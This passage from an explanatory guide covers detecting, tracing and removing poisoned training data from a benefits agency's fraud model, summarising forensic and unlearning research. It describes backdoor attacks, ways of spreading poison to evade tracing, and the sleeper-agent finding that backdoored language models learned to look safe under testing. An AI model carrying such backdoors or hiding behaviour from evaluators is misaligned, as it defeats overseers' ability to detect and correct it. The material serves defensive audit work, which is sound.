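Most of a simple random sample would come from the 76,000 claims changed by accounts the intruder could not have used, which are the least suspicious. Staff can check all 300 claims that changed without a log entry in 50 hours. Another 13,700 claims were changed by accounts the intruder could have used. If 25 of those were altered, staff would need to check about 1,550 to find at least one, assuming no check misses an alteration. Finding one of the 25 by sampling from all 90,000 claims would take 10,160 checks.

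The auditor can also estimate how much riskier some claims are. Suppose she thinks the 14,000 suspicious claims are ten times as likely to be false as the rest. If there are 250 false claims, about 162 would be in that group, and 255 checks there would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If she is wrong and all the claims are equally likely to be false, the same 255 checks have only a 51% chance. She should therefore keep some checks for the other 76,000 claims in case the intruder used an account nobody has identified.

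Sampling each supplier's records separately also helps catch false records that a random sample of the whole dataset could miss. The contractor that digitises paper files sent 1,200 claims after an intruder may have entered its systems. A random sample of 1,070 from the full 90,000 would include only about 14 of them. If 25 of the 1,200 were false, the chance of finding at least one would be about 26%. A separate sample of 134 of the contractor's claims would raise that chance to 95%.

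Once a sample reveals an altered claim, sampling is no longer enough, because the aim is now to remove the tampering, not just detect it. The agency should check every claim that shares an account, supplier, date or unusual combination of entries with the altered one. It should also check all 50 unexplained deletions, because a sample drawn from the current dataset can't contain them.

### When the trusted source is wrong

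A mismatch between two records doesn't show which one is false. SSA's 12,504 erroneous death records came from staff typing the wrong number, or from false reports by relatives, banks and other government bodies. If a benefits agency treated the death register as always right, it would mark living claimants as dead and train its next model on those errors.

Such errors can outnumber an intruder's changes. At the Numident's rate of 4.1%, about 3,700 of the 90,000 claims would differ from the register for ordinary reasons, nearly 15 times as many as the 250 altered claims in the example. Automatically overwriting claims with the register's values would correct the 250 false entries that it covers, but could also replace thousands of true entries with false or outdated ones. The agency should change a claim only after confirming which record is right with a third source, such as the birth certificate.

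An intruder who knows which register the auditors will use may try to alter it too. The agency should ask the register's owner when the entry last changed, who changed it and why. An entry that changed during the exposure window needs the same scrutiny as the claim. If the owner has a copy of the register from before 3 April, the auditor can use it to check facts that do not change, such as a date of birth.

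### Legal limits on matching

Public bodies usually need a legal basis to compare personal data, and finding one can take longer than the audit. HMRC began discussing the travel data with the Home Office in 2021. By 2023 the two departments had settled on the Digital Economy Act, whose fraud powers require a pilot first, and the Cabinet Office approved the pilot in January 2024. An agency that starts such talks on 20 June will probably have to decide what to do about model B before the talks finish. It should make an agreement in advance with the owners of the registers it would need. The agreement should list checking training data as a purpose, because a power to share data to find benefit fraud might not cover it.

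Data protection law also limits how much the agency may send. For its pilot, HMRC gave the Home Office the names, National Insurance numbers, dates of birth and addresses of 200,000 claimants. An auditor checking only dates of birth can send less about each person, and the register's owner can answer "same" or "different" without disclosing its own entry. Checking a sample of 1,390 people is easier to justify than checking a million, though it finds fewer discrepancies.

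The agency should not use the results to decide payments until somebody has investigated them. The Home Office had advised HMRC that travel data alone could not establish where someone lived. HMRC nevertheless suspended payments as soon as it opened an enquiry, and about 14,000 of the claimants turned out to be eligible. When HMRC restarted the programme in March 2026, it gave people a month to prove their eligibility before suspending payments. After an intrusion, an agency has even more reason to wait, because the false entry may be in its own records.

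## Tracing a wrong decision back to the records that caused it

The invented agency can use registers and paper files to check claims without knowing what model B learned from them. It can also start from a decision that looks wrong and search for the training records that produced it.

Suppose a claimant complains in late June that the agency is investigating her for no reason. A caseworker finds nothing wrong in her file, but model B gave her claim a high fraud score. The easiest first step is to score the same claim with model A, which the agency trained before the intruder could have got in. If model A also gives a high score, this intruder is probably not the cause. If only model B does, the cause is probably something that changed between the March and May snapshots.

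### Removing records and retraining

A training record's influence on a decision is how much the model's output would change if the record had not been in the training data. Deleting the record, retraining the model and scoring the claim again measures this directly. If one training run takes ten minutes, doing this for each of a million records would take 19 years.

Testing whole batches is more practical. The agency could undo everything that the compromised accounts had done to the data by 31 May, retrain once, and see whether the claimant's score falls. It could test 50 councils one at a time with another 50 runs. One run for each batch is enough if model B is made of decision trees. If it is a neural network, the agency would have to train it several times with the batch and several times without it, because neural-network training is not exactly repeatable.

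Retraining can also test the effect of deleted records, while the other methods in this section only score records still in the data. If an intruder deleted 41 of the 45 cleared claims in a small group, those methods would point to the five remaining "fraud" labels, all of which are correct. The agency can restore the 50 records whose deletion is unexplained and retrain.

### Estimating influence without retraining

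Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the effect of removing one record by using only the finished model and its training data. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack’s Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, give the formula, here in simpler notation:

influence of record *i* ≈ (1/*n*) × *g*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*ᵢ

- *n* is the number of training records.
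- *g*ᵢ is the gradient for record *i*, a list with one number for each of the model's parameters. Each number gives the rate at which the model's error on the record changes as that parameter changes.
- *g* is the same list for the decision under investigation, with the model's own answer as the label. The ᵀ means that the two lists are multiplied together, entry by entry, and added up.
- *H*, the Hessian, measures how sharply the average error over all the records curves as the parameters move. *H*⁻¹ is its inverse.

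A positive result means that without the record, the model would be less sure of its answer.

The arithmetic can be done by hand for a very simple model. Suppose ten past claims have the same entries as the claimant's, and four are labelled "fraud" (1) and six "correct" (0). The model gives all such claims one score, *θ*, and its error on a claim with label *y* is ½(*θ* − *y*)². The total error is smallest when *θ* is the average label, 0.4. The agency investigates any claim that scores above 0.35, so the answer to trace is "fraud", and the error on that answer is ½(0.4 − 1)², or 0.18.

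The gradient of this error is *θ* − *y*, which is −0.6 for a "fraud" record, 0.4 for a "correct" record and −0.6 for the decision. *H* is 1, so the influence of one "fraud" record is (1/10) × (−0.6) × 1 × (−0.6) = 0.036.

| Record removed | Score after retraining | True change in error | Estimate from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| One "fraud" claim | 0.33 | +0.042 | +0.036 |
| One "correct" claim | 0.44 | −0.026 | −0.024 |

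The estimates are close, and removing any one of the four "fraud" claims would have spared the claimant an investigation. But all four have the same influence, even if caseworkers entered two of the labels and an intruder entered the other two.

The formula assumes that the error has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Neural networks generally do not meet these conditions. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) used influence functions to find poisoned images among the CIFAR-10 photographs. Fewer than 69% of the images the method listed were poisoned (precision), and it listed fewer than 69% of the poisoned images (recall). On ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

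### Records that the model has learned too well

Influence functions are especially poor at finding records that an intruder plants as a group. In the earlier example, 40 false claims share a combination of entries that appears in no honest claim, and together they determine the score of any new claim with that combination. After training, the model predicts the labels of all 40 with near certainty, so their gradients and estimated influence are close to zero. Retraining without one of them would also change little, because the other 39 remain.

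Hammoudeh and Lowd demonstrated the problem by adding 150 handwritten zeros, labelled "airplane", to 10,000 photographs of frogs and airplanes. Networks trained with the zeros always classified a new zero as an airplane, while networks trained without them were close to guessing, so the 150 zeros had clearly caused that answer. They trained 30 networks and used each method to rank all the training images by their influence on that answer. They scored the rankings from 0 to 1, where 1 means that all 150 zeros come first. Influence functions scored 0.029, and a random order gets about 0.015.

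An alternative called TracIn, from *Estimating Training Data Influence*, compares gradients at several points during training instead of only at the end. A version of it scored 0.309. The correction that Hammoudeh and Lowd propose is to divide every gradient by its own length, which they call renormalising. The result is gradient aggregated similarity (GAS):

GAS of record *i* = Σ (*η*/*b*) × (*g*ᵢ · *g*) / (|*g*ᵢ| |*g*|)

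The sum runs over saved copies of the model from different stages of training. *η* is the size of the training step at that stage and *b* is the number of records used in each step. The fraction is 1 if the record and the decision pull the model in exactly the same direction, 0 if their directions are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

Suppose the decision's gradient is (0.6, 0.8). A planted record has the gradient (0.003, 0.004), and an honest record that is hard for the model has (3, −2). Multiplying each record's gradient by the decision's, component by component, and adding the products gives 0.005 for the planted record and 0.2 for the honest one, so the honest record looks 40 times as influential. Dividing each sum by the lengths of the two gradients gives 1 for the planted record and 0.06 for the honest one. In the test with the zeros, GAS scored 0.977.

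Hammoudeh and Lowd also tested it on attacks against image, speech and text models, and report that it often found every planted record without listing a clean one. The program must calculate a gradient for every training record at every saved stage, which means ten million gradients for a million claims and ten stages. An auditor can reuse these gradients to trace other decisions. If the agency saved no intermediate copies of model B, it would have to repeat the training to make them.

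### Discarding innocent clusters

Shan and colleagues search for groups of records instead of scoring them one at a time. Their method, also called Poison Forensics, needs the wrong decision, the model and all its training data. It works by elimination:

1. Treat every training record as a suspect.
2. For each record, calculate how the model's last layer would start to change if the model had to give a "no knowledge" answer, meaning equal probability for every class. Records that affected the model in similar ways get similar results.
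3. Use these results to split the suspects into two clusters.
4. For each cluster, adjust a copy of the model until it gives the "no knowledge" answer on that cluster while still fitting the rest of the training data. This imitates retraining without the cluster but takes much less time.
5. Give the copy the input that led to the wrong decision. If it is at least as confident in the wrong answer as the original model was, the cluster is innocent and drops out.
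6. Split the remaining suspects again, and stop when no cluster can be discarded.

The researchers traced 1,000 wrong outputs for each combination of attack and dataset. The table gives six of the nine combinations.

| Attack | Data | Training records | Precision | Recall | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square, labels changed | CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 99.5% | 98.9% | 11 |
| Yellow square, labels changed | ImageNet | 1,281,167 | 99.1% | 99.1% | 143 |
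| Calculated patch, labels changed | VGGFace (faces) | 2,622,000 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 209 |
| Real glasses, labels changed | Wenger Face | 762 | 99.5% | 97.1% | 2 |
| Witches' Brew, labels correct | ImageNet | 1,281,167 | 99.1% | 97.9% | 194 |
| Backdoor, labels correct | EMBER (malware) | 600,000 | 99.2% | 98.2% | 58 |

Of these, EMBER is most like a table of claims, because it describes each computer program with 2,351 numbers. In the glasses attack, the poisoned photographs that the method missed contributed little to the attack's success. Removing them lowered it by only 0.08%, compared with 1.02% for removing the same number of poisoned photographs at random.

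Precision was high largely because so much of the training data was poisoned, 10% in the attacks with changed labels. The ImageNet result implies that the method wrongly listed about 0.1% of the clean images. At the same error rates, if the agency had 250 false claims in a million, the method would list 248 of them along with about 1,000 honest claims, and precision would be 20%. Limiting the initial suspects to the 90,000 new or changed claims would raise precision to about 73%. The clusters might also separate less cleanly with so little poison.

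### When one label is much more common

Both methods do worse when the training data contains far more of one label than another. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024) put a trigger in 10% of the images in an unbalanced sample of CIFAR-10, with one of the more common classes as the attacker's label. Both methods found all the poisoned images, but Poison Forensics also wrongly flagged 18.9% of the clean images as poisoned, and GAS, which they combined with a clustering step of their own, wrongly flagged 19.1%.

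The likely reason is that every honest record with the common label pushes the model towards that label, whatever the input, and so appears to have contributed to the wrong answer. At a benefits agency the common label is "correct", since fraud is rare, so the finding applies most directly to an intruder who wants fraudulent claims to pass. At an error rate of 19%, the list would include about 17,000 honest claims from the exposure window, which would take about 2,800 hours to check at ten minutes each. Jia and colleagues did not test the reverse case, in which the attacker's label is the rare one, as it would be for the claimant under investigation.

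FLForensics reduces the error by scoring each record twice, once against the wrong decision and once against a neutral input with the same label. A clean record with that label scores high on both, while a poisoned record scores high only on the wrong decision. In the same test, FLForensics wrongly listed 0.8% of the clean images and missed 0.5% of the poisoned ones. The neutral input can be random noise, or an agency could use an ordinary claim that model B rightly passed.

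*Delta-Influence* makes a similar comparison by altering the input that produced the wrong output. The change is meant to break the input's link to the poisoned records while leaving its link to clean ones mostly unaffected. Records whose influence then drops sharply are the suspects. For a benefits claim, an auditor might replace an odd rent of £117.43 with a typical one and see which past claims lose influence.

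### From records to suppliers

If a trace leads to many records, the auditor next checks whether they came from the same place. FLForensics was originally designed for federated learning, where participants keep their records to themselves and send model updates to a central server, which combines the updates and stores some of them. After a wrong decision, FLForensics calculates how far each participant's updates moved the model towards the wrong answer, and does the same for the neutral input. It then clusters the participants by their two scores.

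Jia and colleagues tested FLForensics mostly with 100 participants, 20 of them malicious, on four image datasets and one of tweets. Across three attacks, it wrongly flagged at most 3.8% of the innocent participants and missed at most 12.5% of the malicious ones. Poison Forensics, adapted to the same task, wrongly flagged up to 37.5% of the innocent participants. When each malicious participant attacked in only a fifth of the rounds, chosen at random, FLForensics missed 35% of them, but the attack then worked only 20% of the time. The researchers did not test fewer than 10% malicious participants, so their results don't cover a single malicious council among 100.

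*UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama et al., 2024) considers organisations that supply encrypted records to a joint training run, so that nobody sees anyone else's data. It scores every record with GAS and gives each supplier the average of its *k* highest scores, because averaging all the scores would hide a small attack. Suppose 32 of a council's 4,200 claims are false and score 0.9, while the rest score 0.1. The council's overall average is 0.106, close to an honest council's 0.1, but the average of its 32 highest scores is 0.9.

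The researchers compared UTrace with unlearning, which means adjusting the model to forget one supplier's data and checking whether the wrong answer goes away. They divided CIFAR-10 among ten suppliers and set the threshold so that ordinary errors would lead to an accusation about 0.1% of the time. The table shows the share of malicious suppliers that each method caught.

| Attack | UTrace, one malicious supplier | UTrace, four | Unlearning, one | Unlearning, four |
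|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, labels changed | 99.8% | 95.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong labels for one subgroup | 72.2% | 24.0% | 92.1% | 1.6% |
| Witches' Brew, labels correct | 50.0% | 0% | 25.0% | 0% |
| Sleeper Agent backdoor, labels correct | 35.3% | 0.2% | 79.4% | 9.4% |

Spreading the poison over four suppliers defeated both methods in the two attacks that left labels correct. Unlearning is particularly weak when suppliers share data. If two councils hold copies of the same false claims, unlearning one council's data leaves the other's copies in place, so the wrong answer survives and both councils look innocent. A GAS score does not depend on the number of copies. Rose and colleagues also found that adding random label errors to the poisoned images cut unlearning's detection rate for the first attack to 22% with one malicious supplier and to zero with four, while UTrace still caught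 at least 95%. Poison Forensics uses a similar kind of approximate unlearning, so the results of its own evasion tests, in which precision and recall fell by less than 4%, may be too optimistic.

UTrace's ranking of suppliers was more reliable than the threshold it used to flag them as malicious. When four suppliers provided wrong labels, the threshold caught only 24% of them, but a malicious supplier was almost always at the top of the ranking. An agency that only wants to know whose claims to check first can use the ranking and ignore the threshold.

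### What carries over to councils that pool their data

The agency holds its councils' claims in readable form, so it does not need UTrace's encryption, which accounts for much of the computing time. Preparing the encrypted gradients took between 374 and 1,372 hours, depending on how far the participants trusted the computers involved. The agency can use the scoring method unchanged to score each claim, then group the results by the "supplier" field in its provenance records.

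The accuracy figures transfer less well. Rose and colleagues gave all ten suppliers nearly the same mix of images, but a seaside council may have mostly pensioners and a city council mostly families. The seaside council could then rank high for any decision about a pensioner. Jia and colleagues tested uneven data, and their second score should help if the neutral input is another pensioner's claim. Their method for participants' updates applies only if the councils train a model jointly without sharing their claims.

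A trace to Council 12 also does not show that anyone there did anything wrong. An intruder who used the late-results program's account would leave false labels under many councils' names. The agency should compare the suspect labels with the council's original file before raising the matter with the council.

Language models are harder to trace. Rose and colleagues' text experiments used a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. In one attack, UTrace caught 81% of malicious suppliers, while unlearning caught 5%. This is weak evidence of how either method would perform on a model that writes letters. If the agency bought its model, it can usually trace an answer only to the documents it used for fine-tuning. If the model retrieves passages to answer questions, a log of the passages it used is a better place to start.

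### Finding a decision to trace

All these methods start from a wrong decision, unlike the detectors that screen data and models before anything has gone wrong. The agency can learn of some wrong decisions through complaints from people it investigated without cause. Nobody is likely to complain when a backdoor lets a fraudulent claim through, so the agency is more likely to find those errors by reviewing randomly chosen claims.

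A program by Hammoudeh and Lowd can help an auditor who has many doubtful decisions and does not know which ones an attacker caused. It calculates how much the training records influenced each decision, then ranks the decisions by how many unusually influential records they have. An agency could run it on the decisions successfully appealed in a given month.

Most wrong decisions have innocent causes, and tracing them also turns up influential records. *Estimating Training Data Influence* suggests using TracIn to find and correct ordinary labelling mistakes. Jia and colleagues adapted FLForensics to distinguish errors caused by an attack from ordinary ones by checking whether the wrong decision and the neutral input gave participants similar scores. The adapted method recognised 48 of 50 attack errors and 49 of 50 ordinary ones. At those rates, if tampering caused only ten of 1,000 wrong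 decisions overturned on appeal, the method would flag about ten of those and 20 of the others.

### From a trace to a check

An auditor can compare the claims on a trace with the logs. The accounts that the intruder could have used changed at most 13,700 of the million claims in the data, or 1.4%. If the trace of the claimant's decision lists 60 claims, about one of them would be among those 13,700 by chance. If 40 of them are, the auditor should check those 40 first, which would take less than seven hours at ten minutes each. She should still allow for an innocent explanation, such as a rule change in May that made recent claims more relevant to the decision.

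The trace cannot show why anyone entered the records. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that without information about how the data is structured, backdoor records are indistinguishable from features that occur naturally. For example, 40 real frauds organised by one landlord would share an unusual combination of entries and strongly influence the score of any similar claim, just as 40 planted records would. To tell them apart, the auditor has to check the councils' files and ask the officers named as labellers. If an officer confirms that she refused a claim and the evidence supports her, the "fraud" label is correct, however much it contributed to the wrong decision.

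## What retraining, rolling back and unlearning remove

Correcting the false claims does not change model B, so the agency also has to repair or replace the model. Suppose the intruder altered 250 claims and staff have found some of them by checking records against outside sources or tracing wrong decisions. The remedies differ a lot in cost, but most do nothing about the altered claims that nobody has found.

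### Retraining from the start

If staff correct every altered claim and restore every wrongly deleted one, a new model trained from scratch will contain none of the tampering. Researchers therefore usually judge other remedies by how closely their results match those of retraining. Retraining takes the agency ten minutes, so computing time is not an obstacle.

In *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), Goel, Prabhu and colleagues tested how well retraining works when some of the poisoned data remains. They put a small white patch on 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs and gave them all the same label. They then removed between 10% and 100% of the poisoned images, retrained, and checked how the new model classified images with the patch. Retraining brought no improvement until they had removed about 80% of the poisoned images. With 70% removed, the remaining 150 were enough to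 keep the backdoor working. The pattern was similar when they poisoned only 0.2% of the training data.

Partial removal helped more when the researchers had instead swapped the labels on half of the cat and dog photographs. The retrained model improved steadily as they found more of the swapped ones, probably because thousands of correctly labelled cats and dogs counteract the false labels, while no clean image counteracts the effect of the patch.

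If the intruder planted 250 claims with a trigger and staff found 175, the other 75 might preserve the backdoor. It is safer to leave out every change the compromised accounts made and every unlogged change, whether or not anyone has shown it to be false. That affects 14,000 claims, or 1.4% of the dataset, and the agency can use the March version of any claim that existed then. The late-results program records reviews that finish late, which may well be the difficult ones. The March versions lack those results, so some labels will be out of date.

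Retraining also repeats the effects of any tampering outside the records. If the intruder edited the cleaning code, that code will damage the new training data in the same way. If model B chose which claims to investigate, the labels from those investigations will carry its bias into the next model. An agency that fine-tunes a purchased language model normally retrains by starting again from the same model, so a backdoor in it can survive.

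### Rolling back

The agency can return model A to service within minutes if it still has the file and the software that prepares claims for it. It should check the file against a hash it stored outside its own network before 3 April. The Coalition for Secure AI advises organisations to keep secure backups of their models and to practise restoring them, because an untested backup may not work.

Model A contains none of this intruder's changes, but it does contain every other fault in the 31 March data. If an agency had retrained to reduce disparities between groups, as DWP decided to do, rolling back would restore those disparities. Model A was also not trained on data from April and May. If rents rose in April or the agency added a question to the claim form, the model's scores may be less accurate than they were in the spring. The agency should test it on recent claims whose outcomes staff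 have checked. The coalition recommends testing a restored model against performance and fairness thresholds, then bringing the service back in stages under closer monitoring than usual.

Rolling back leaves the false claims in the dataset, so the next scheduled retraining would use them again. If the exposure window turns out to have begun before 31 March, the agency will have to restore an older model, which will be further out of date.

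### Further training on clean data

In further training, the agency keeps training the suspect model on records it trusts. For a large language model, this costs far less than retraining from scratch.

The best-known evidence against relying on retraining is a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, described in the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025). The researchers trained "sleeper agents", language models with backdoors, and then applied standard safety training. This included fine-tuning on good examples, rewarding answers that people prefer, and adversarial training, which provokes bad behaviour and trains the model to avoid it. The backdoors could survive all three. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it looked safe in tests while the backdoor remained.

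Later results are more mixed. Further training can weaken a simple backdoor, such as the one in the 250-document experiment. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, found that success in removing poison depends heavily on what the poison was meant to do. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on 25,000 film reviews, with poison in both training sets. They then continued training on only the clean records, using up to a tenth of the original computation.

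Further training worked fairly well against poison meant to lower accuracy in general. With 1,250 poisoned photographs, it raised accuracy from 69.6% to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% after full retraining. It typically failed to remove the effect of poison meant to change the answer for chosen inputs, even though overall accuracy stayed close to that of a retrained model.

The researchers suggest two reasons, which they tested on simpler models. Poison moves a model further than the same number of ordinary records would, so undoing it takes more training. It also moves the model in a direction that clean records hardly affect. In the agency's case, training model B on clean claims without the trigger would hardly change its response to the trigger.

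### Exact unlearning with SISA

Unlearning means removing the effect of chosen records from a trained model. Most research on it is meant to help honour people's requests to delete their personal data. A method is exact if the resulting model could equally have come from training without those records.

In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training. The owner divides the records into shards and trains a separate model on each, with no information passing between the models. The models vote on how to classify each new case. To remove a record, the owner retrains only the model whose shard contained it.

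Suppose an agency has a large neural network that costs £20,000 to train on a million claims. The agency divides the claims into 20 shards of 50,000, so retraining on one shard costs about £1,000. If *K* bad claims are scattered at random over *S* shards, the expected number of shards to retrain is *S*(1 − (1 − 1/*S*)^*K*).

| Bad claims found | Shards to retrain, on average | Cost |
|---|---|---|
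| 1 | 1 | £1,000 |
| 8 | 6.7 | £6,700 |
| 25 | 14.5 | £14,500 |
| 250 | 20 | £20,000 |

SISA therefore saves nothing if the agency finds 250 scattered claims. It saves more if the agency divides the claims into shards by supplier. If the contractor's 100,000 claims fill two shards of their own, the agency can remove any number of false claims among them for at most £2,000. Bourtoule and colleagues tested a similar idea, grouping records that people were more likely to ask to have deleted. The drawback is that a model trained only on scanned paper files may perform poorly on online claims.

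Slicing saves more time within a shard. The owner trains the model on one slice of the shard, saves a copy, then adds the next slice and repeats. To remove a record, the owner goes back to the last copy saved before that record was added. An agency that ordered its slices by date of last change could go back to the last copy trained only on records last changed before 3 April.

With 20 shards of 50 slices each, removing one record could be up to 510 times as fast as full retraining. The measured gains were much smaller because Bourtoule and colleagues removed several records. Removing eight from a set of shopping records was 4.63 times as fast as retraining, and removing 18 from a set of photographed house numbers was 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder task, removing 39 records was only 1.36 times as fast, and accuracy fell by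 19.45 points even when any of the model's five best guesses could count as correct. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced the drop to about two points, but the owner has to trust that model's training data too.

*An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) notes that any kind of model, including decision trees, can use SISA without slicing. Trees gain nothing from slices because the program has to rebuild them whenever new data arrives. If model B is made of trees and trains in ten minutes, the agency has little reason to use SISA.

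Like full retraining, SISA removes only the records that staff have identified. If they find 175 of 250 planted claims, the other 75 stay in their shards, and the votes of the models trained on those shards still count toward the final prediction.

### Approximate unlearning

Approximate methods start from the finished model and adjust it, or retrain only some of its layers. They take less compute, but usually come with no guarantee that the records' influence is gone.

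Pawelczyk and colleagues tested eight methods, including further training, and gave each one a complete list of the poisoned records, which a real agency would rarely have. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 after an attack meant to make the classifier worse overall. Full retraining reached 89.2%.

| Repair | 750 poisoned images | 1,250 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 69.6% |
| Further training on the clean images | 87.7% | 86.7% |
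| SCRUB, which trains a copy to differ from the old model on the poison and match it elsewhere | 85.5% | 84.2% |
| Further training of the last layers only | 71.2% | 63.8% |
| Retraining the last layers from scratch | 49.9% | 43.3% |
| Gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse on the poison | 10.0% | 10.0% |

The last three repairs left the model worse than no repair, and random guessing among ten classes would score 10%. No method matched retraining on every kind of poison, and success on one task did not carry over to another. For example, gradient ascent reduced the effect of targeted poison in the image classifier but brought no similar improvement in GPT-2. In a version revised in January 2026, the researchers conclude that these methods are not yet ready for practical use against poisoning. *MUBox* (2025), which also gave its unlearning methods the full list of poisoned records,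 found that their success varied significantly with the type and setting of the attack.

A supplier could also wrongly believe that it had unlearned the poison. The usual check is a membership test, which measures whether the model is still unusually good at predicting the removed records. Pawelczyk and colleagues devised a stricter test. They added random noise to some of the images before training, kept a copy of the noise, and checked after unlearning whether the model's gradients still correlated with it. Most methods did well on the membership test, but the noise test showed that none had fully removed the images' influence. A buyer should therefore ask which test a supplier used.

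### Unlearning when only some of the bad records are known

Goel and colleagues' experiment was closer to the agency's situation because the methods received only part of the list of poisoned images. One method, selective synaptic dampening (SSD), removed the white-patch backdoor when given just 10% of the poisoned images, and did far better than retraining.

SSD compares how much each model parameter matters for the known bad records and for the rest of the data, then shrinks the parameters that matter disproportionately for the bad records. Because all the poisoned images rely on the same few parameters, 50 examples can be enough to identify those parameters. In the backdoored model, some parameters were about 800 times as important for the bad records as for the others. When the tampering swapped cat and dog labels, no parameter was even 200 times as important, and SSD failed completely.

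SSD also reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 images without the patch, by an average of 8.9 percentage points from 90.5%. Schoepf and Foster (2024) responded in *Potion* with a version that is less sensitive to outliers. They report that it removes poison better and cuts the average accuracy loss from 5.68% to 1.41%.

Pawelczyk and colleagues also tested SSD, but against different attacks, and found that it did not fully remove the poison. Their attacks included Witches' Brew, which makes faint changes to many images and leaves their labels correct. The white patch and changed label in the results above create a simple link between a feature and a class, which a few parameters can hold. An agency that does not know what the intruder did can't tell in advance which result applies to it.

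Goel and colleagues tested the methods on a medical dataset with only two labels, cancer and no cancer. SCRUB, which pushes the model away from the recorded label, did well there with only some of the poison identified, because if one label is wrong the other must be right. This finding may apply to a benefits model, which usually also has two labels. However, the same push would do harm if staff had wrongly listed an honest claim as false. The researchers mention such mistakes as a further complication but did not test them.

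They also assumed that the known bad records were a random sample of all the bad ones. The agency's sample would not be random, because staff find false claims by following particular accounts and suppliers. If the intruder planted a backdoor through one account and mislabelled a small group through another, staff might find examples of only one of these attacks.

*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) still says that a retrained model is not the gold standard while unknown bad records remain, and that unlearning gets harder as the share of bad records identified falls. *Hard to Forget* (2021) adds that an attacker can choose records that make some forms of unlearning very slow, so a method that handles ordinary deletion requests quickly may be slow after an intrusion.

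### Models with a provable limit

An agency can also build a model in advance so that a few altered records cannot change most of its decisions. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into many parts and trains a separate model on each. The models then vote on each decision. A fixed rule assigns every record to a part using only that record's contents, so adding or deleting one record affects only one part and changes at most one vote.

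For a decision with two possible answers, the number of additions and deletions that cannot change the result is:

⌊(*votes for the winner* − *votes for the loser* − *t*) / 2⌋

Here *t* is 1 if a tie would go to the loser and 0 if it would go to the winner, and the brackets mean rounding down.

Suppose the agency divides its million claims among 250 voters, 4,000 each. For one claimant, 160 vote to investigate and 90 vote against, and a tie means no investigation. The limit is (160 − 90 − 1) / 2 = 34.5, which rounds down to 34. If 34 of the 160 votes switched, the result would still be 126 to 124 for an investigation. If 35 switched, the vote would be tied and the agency would not investigate her.

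Altering a claim counts as one deletion and one addition, because the new version may belong to a different part. The guarantee therefore covers 17 alterations. If the agency instead assigned claims by a permanent claim number that the intruder could not change, each alteration would affect only one voter and the guarantee would cover 34.

This guarantee is useful after an intrusion even if nobody has found the altered claims. If the agency could show that the intruder altered no more than 17 claims and changed nothing else, it would know that this claimant would have been investigated even without the intrusion. Staff could then review only the decisions with narrower margins. The investigation may still have been wrong, because all 160 voters could make the same mistake without any tampering.

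Accuracy falls because each voter is trained on so little data. The table's third column gives the number of changes at which the model still provably classified half of the test images correctly.

| Images | Voters | Changes | Accuracy without poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% |
| Road signs | 50 | 20 | 89.2% |
| Road signs | 100 | 4 | 55.9% |
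| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 9 | 70.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 55.7% |

Goel and colleagues' ordinary network reached about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, though its design was different. Adding voters can in principle raise the limit, up to half the number of voters, but weak voters disagree with one another, which shrinks the vote margins.

Levine and Feizi have a better result for attackers who can change only labels. Each voter learns from all the images but only from its own share of the labels. With 1,000 voters, the CIFAR-10 model reached 89.0% accuracy, and its predictions on half of the test images withstood 392 changes to the training labels. The agency could not rely on this version, because its intruder may have had an administrator's password, which would have allowed changes to any entry.

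To withstand 250 alterations with claims assigned by number, the agency would need at least 501 voters, all agreeing. Each voter would train on about 2,000 claims, only about 40 of them fraudulent if the fraud rate were 2%. Most voters would train on no claims from a group of 50 claimants. An intruder would therefore struggle to mislead the model about that group, but the model would also fail to learn any real patterns in it.

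A column calculated from many claims, such as a district's refusal rate, can break the guarantee because one false label may then influence many voters. The agency would have to calculate such columns separately for each part. Levine and Feizi corrected a minor error of this kind in software they had adopted, which adjusted every part using figures from the whole training set.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends the method, raising its limits by using each part to train several voters. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, no defence can beat these voting methods by more than a constant factor. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the protection also covers backdoors, provided the trigger would not work on a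 model trained without poison.

### Testing a suspect model against clean ones

The agency may want to know whether model B, or a repaired version of it, behaves like a model that never saw the tampering. Comparing it with a single clean model is not enough, because two neural networks trained on the same data can differ. Bourtoule and colleagues define successful unlearning in terms of the range of models that training might produce, and an acceptance test can do the same.

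The agency trains 19 models on data it believes to be clean, each with a different random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. All 19 models and model B then score the same 10,000 claims. A program calculates how often each of the 20 models disagrees with the others on whether to investigate a claim. Suppose the clean models disagree with the rest on between 100 and 140 claims each, and model B on 190. If model B came from the same process as the others, it would have only a one in 20 chance of disagreeing the most. At ten minutes a run, the training takes just over three hours.

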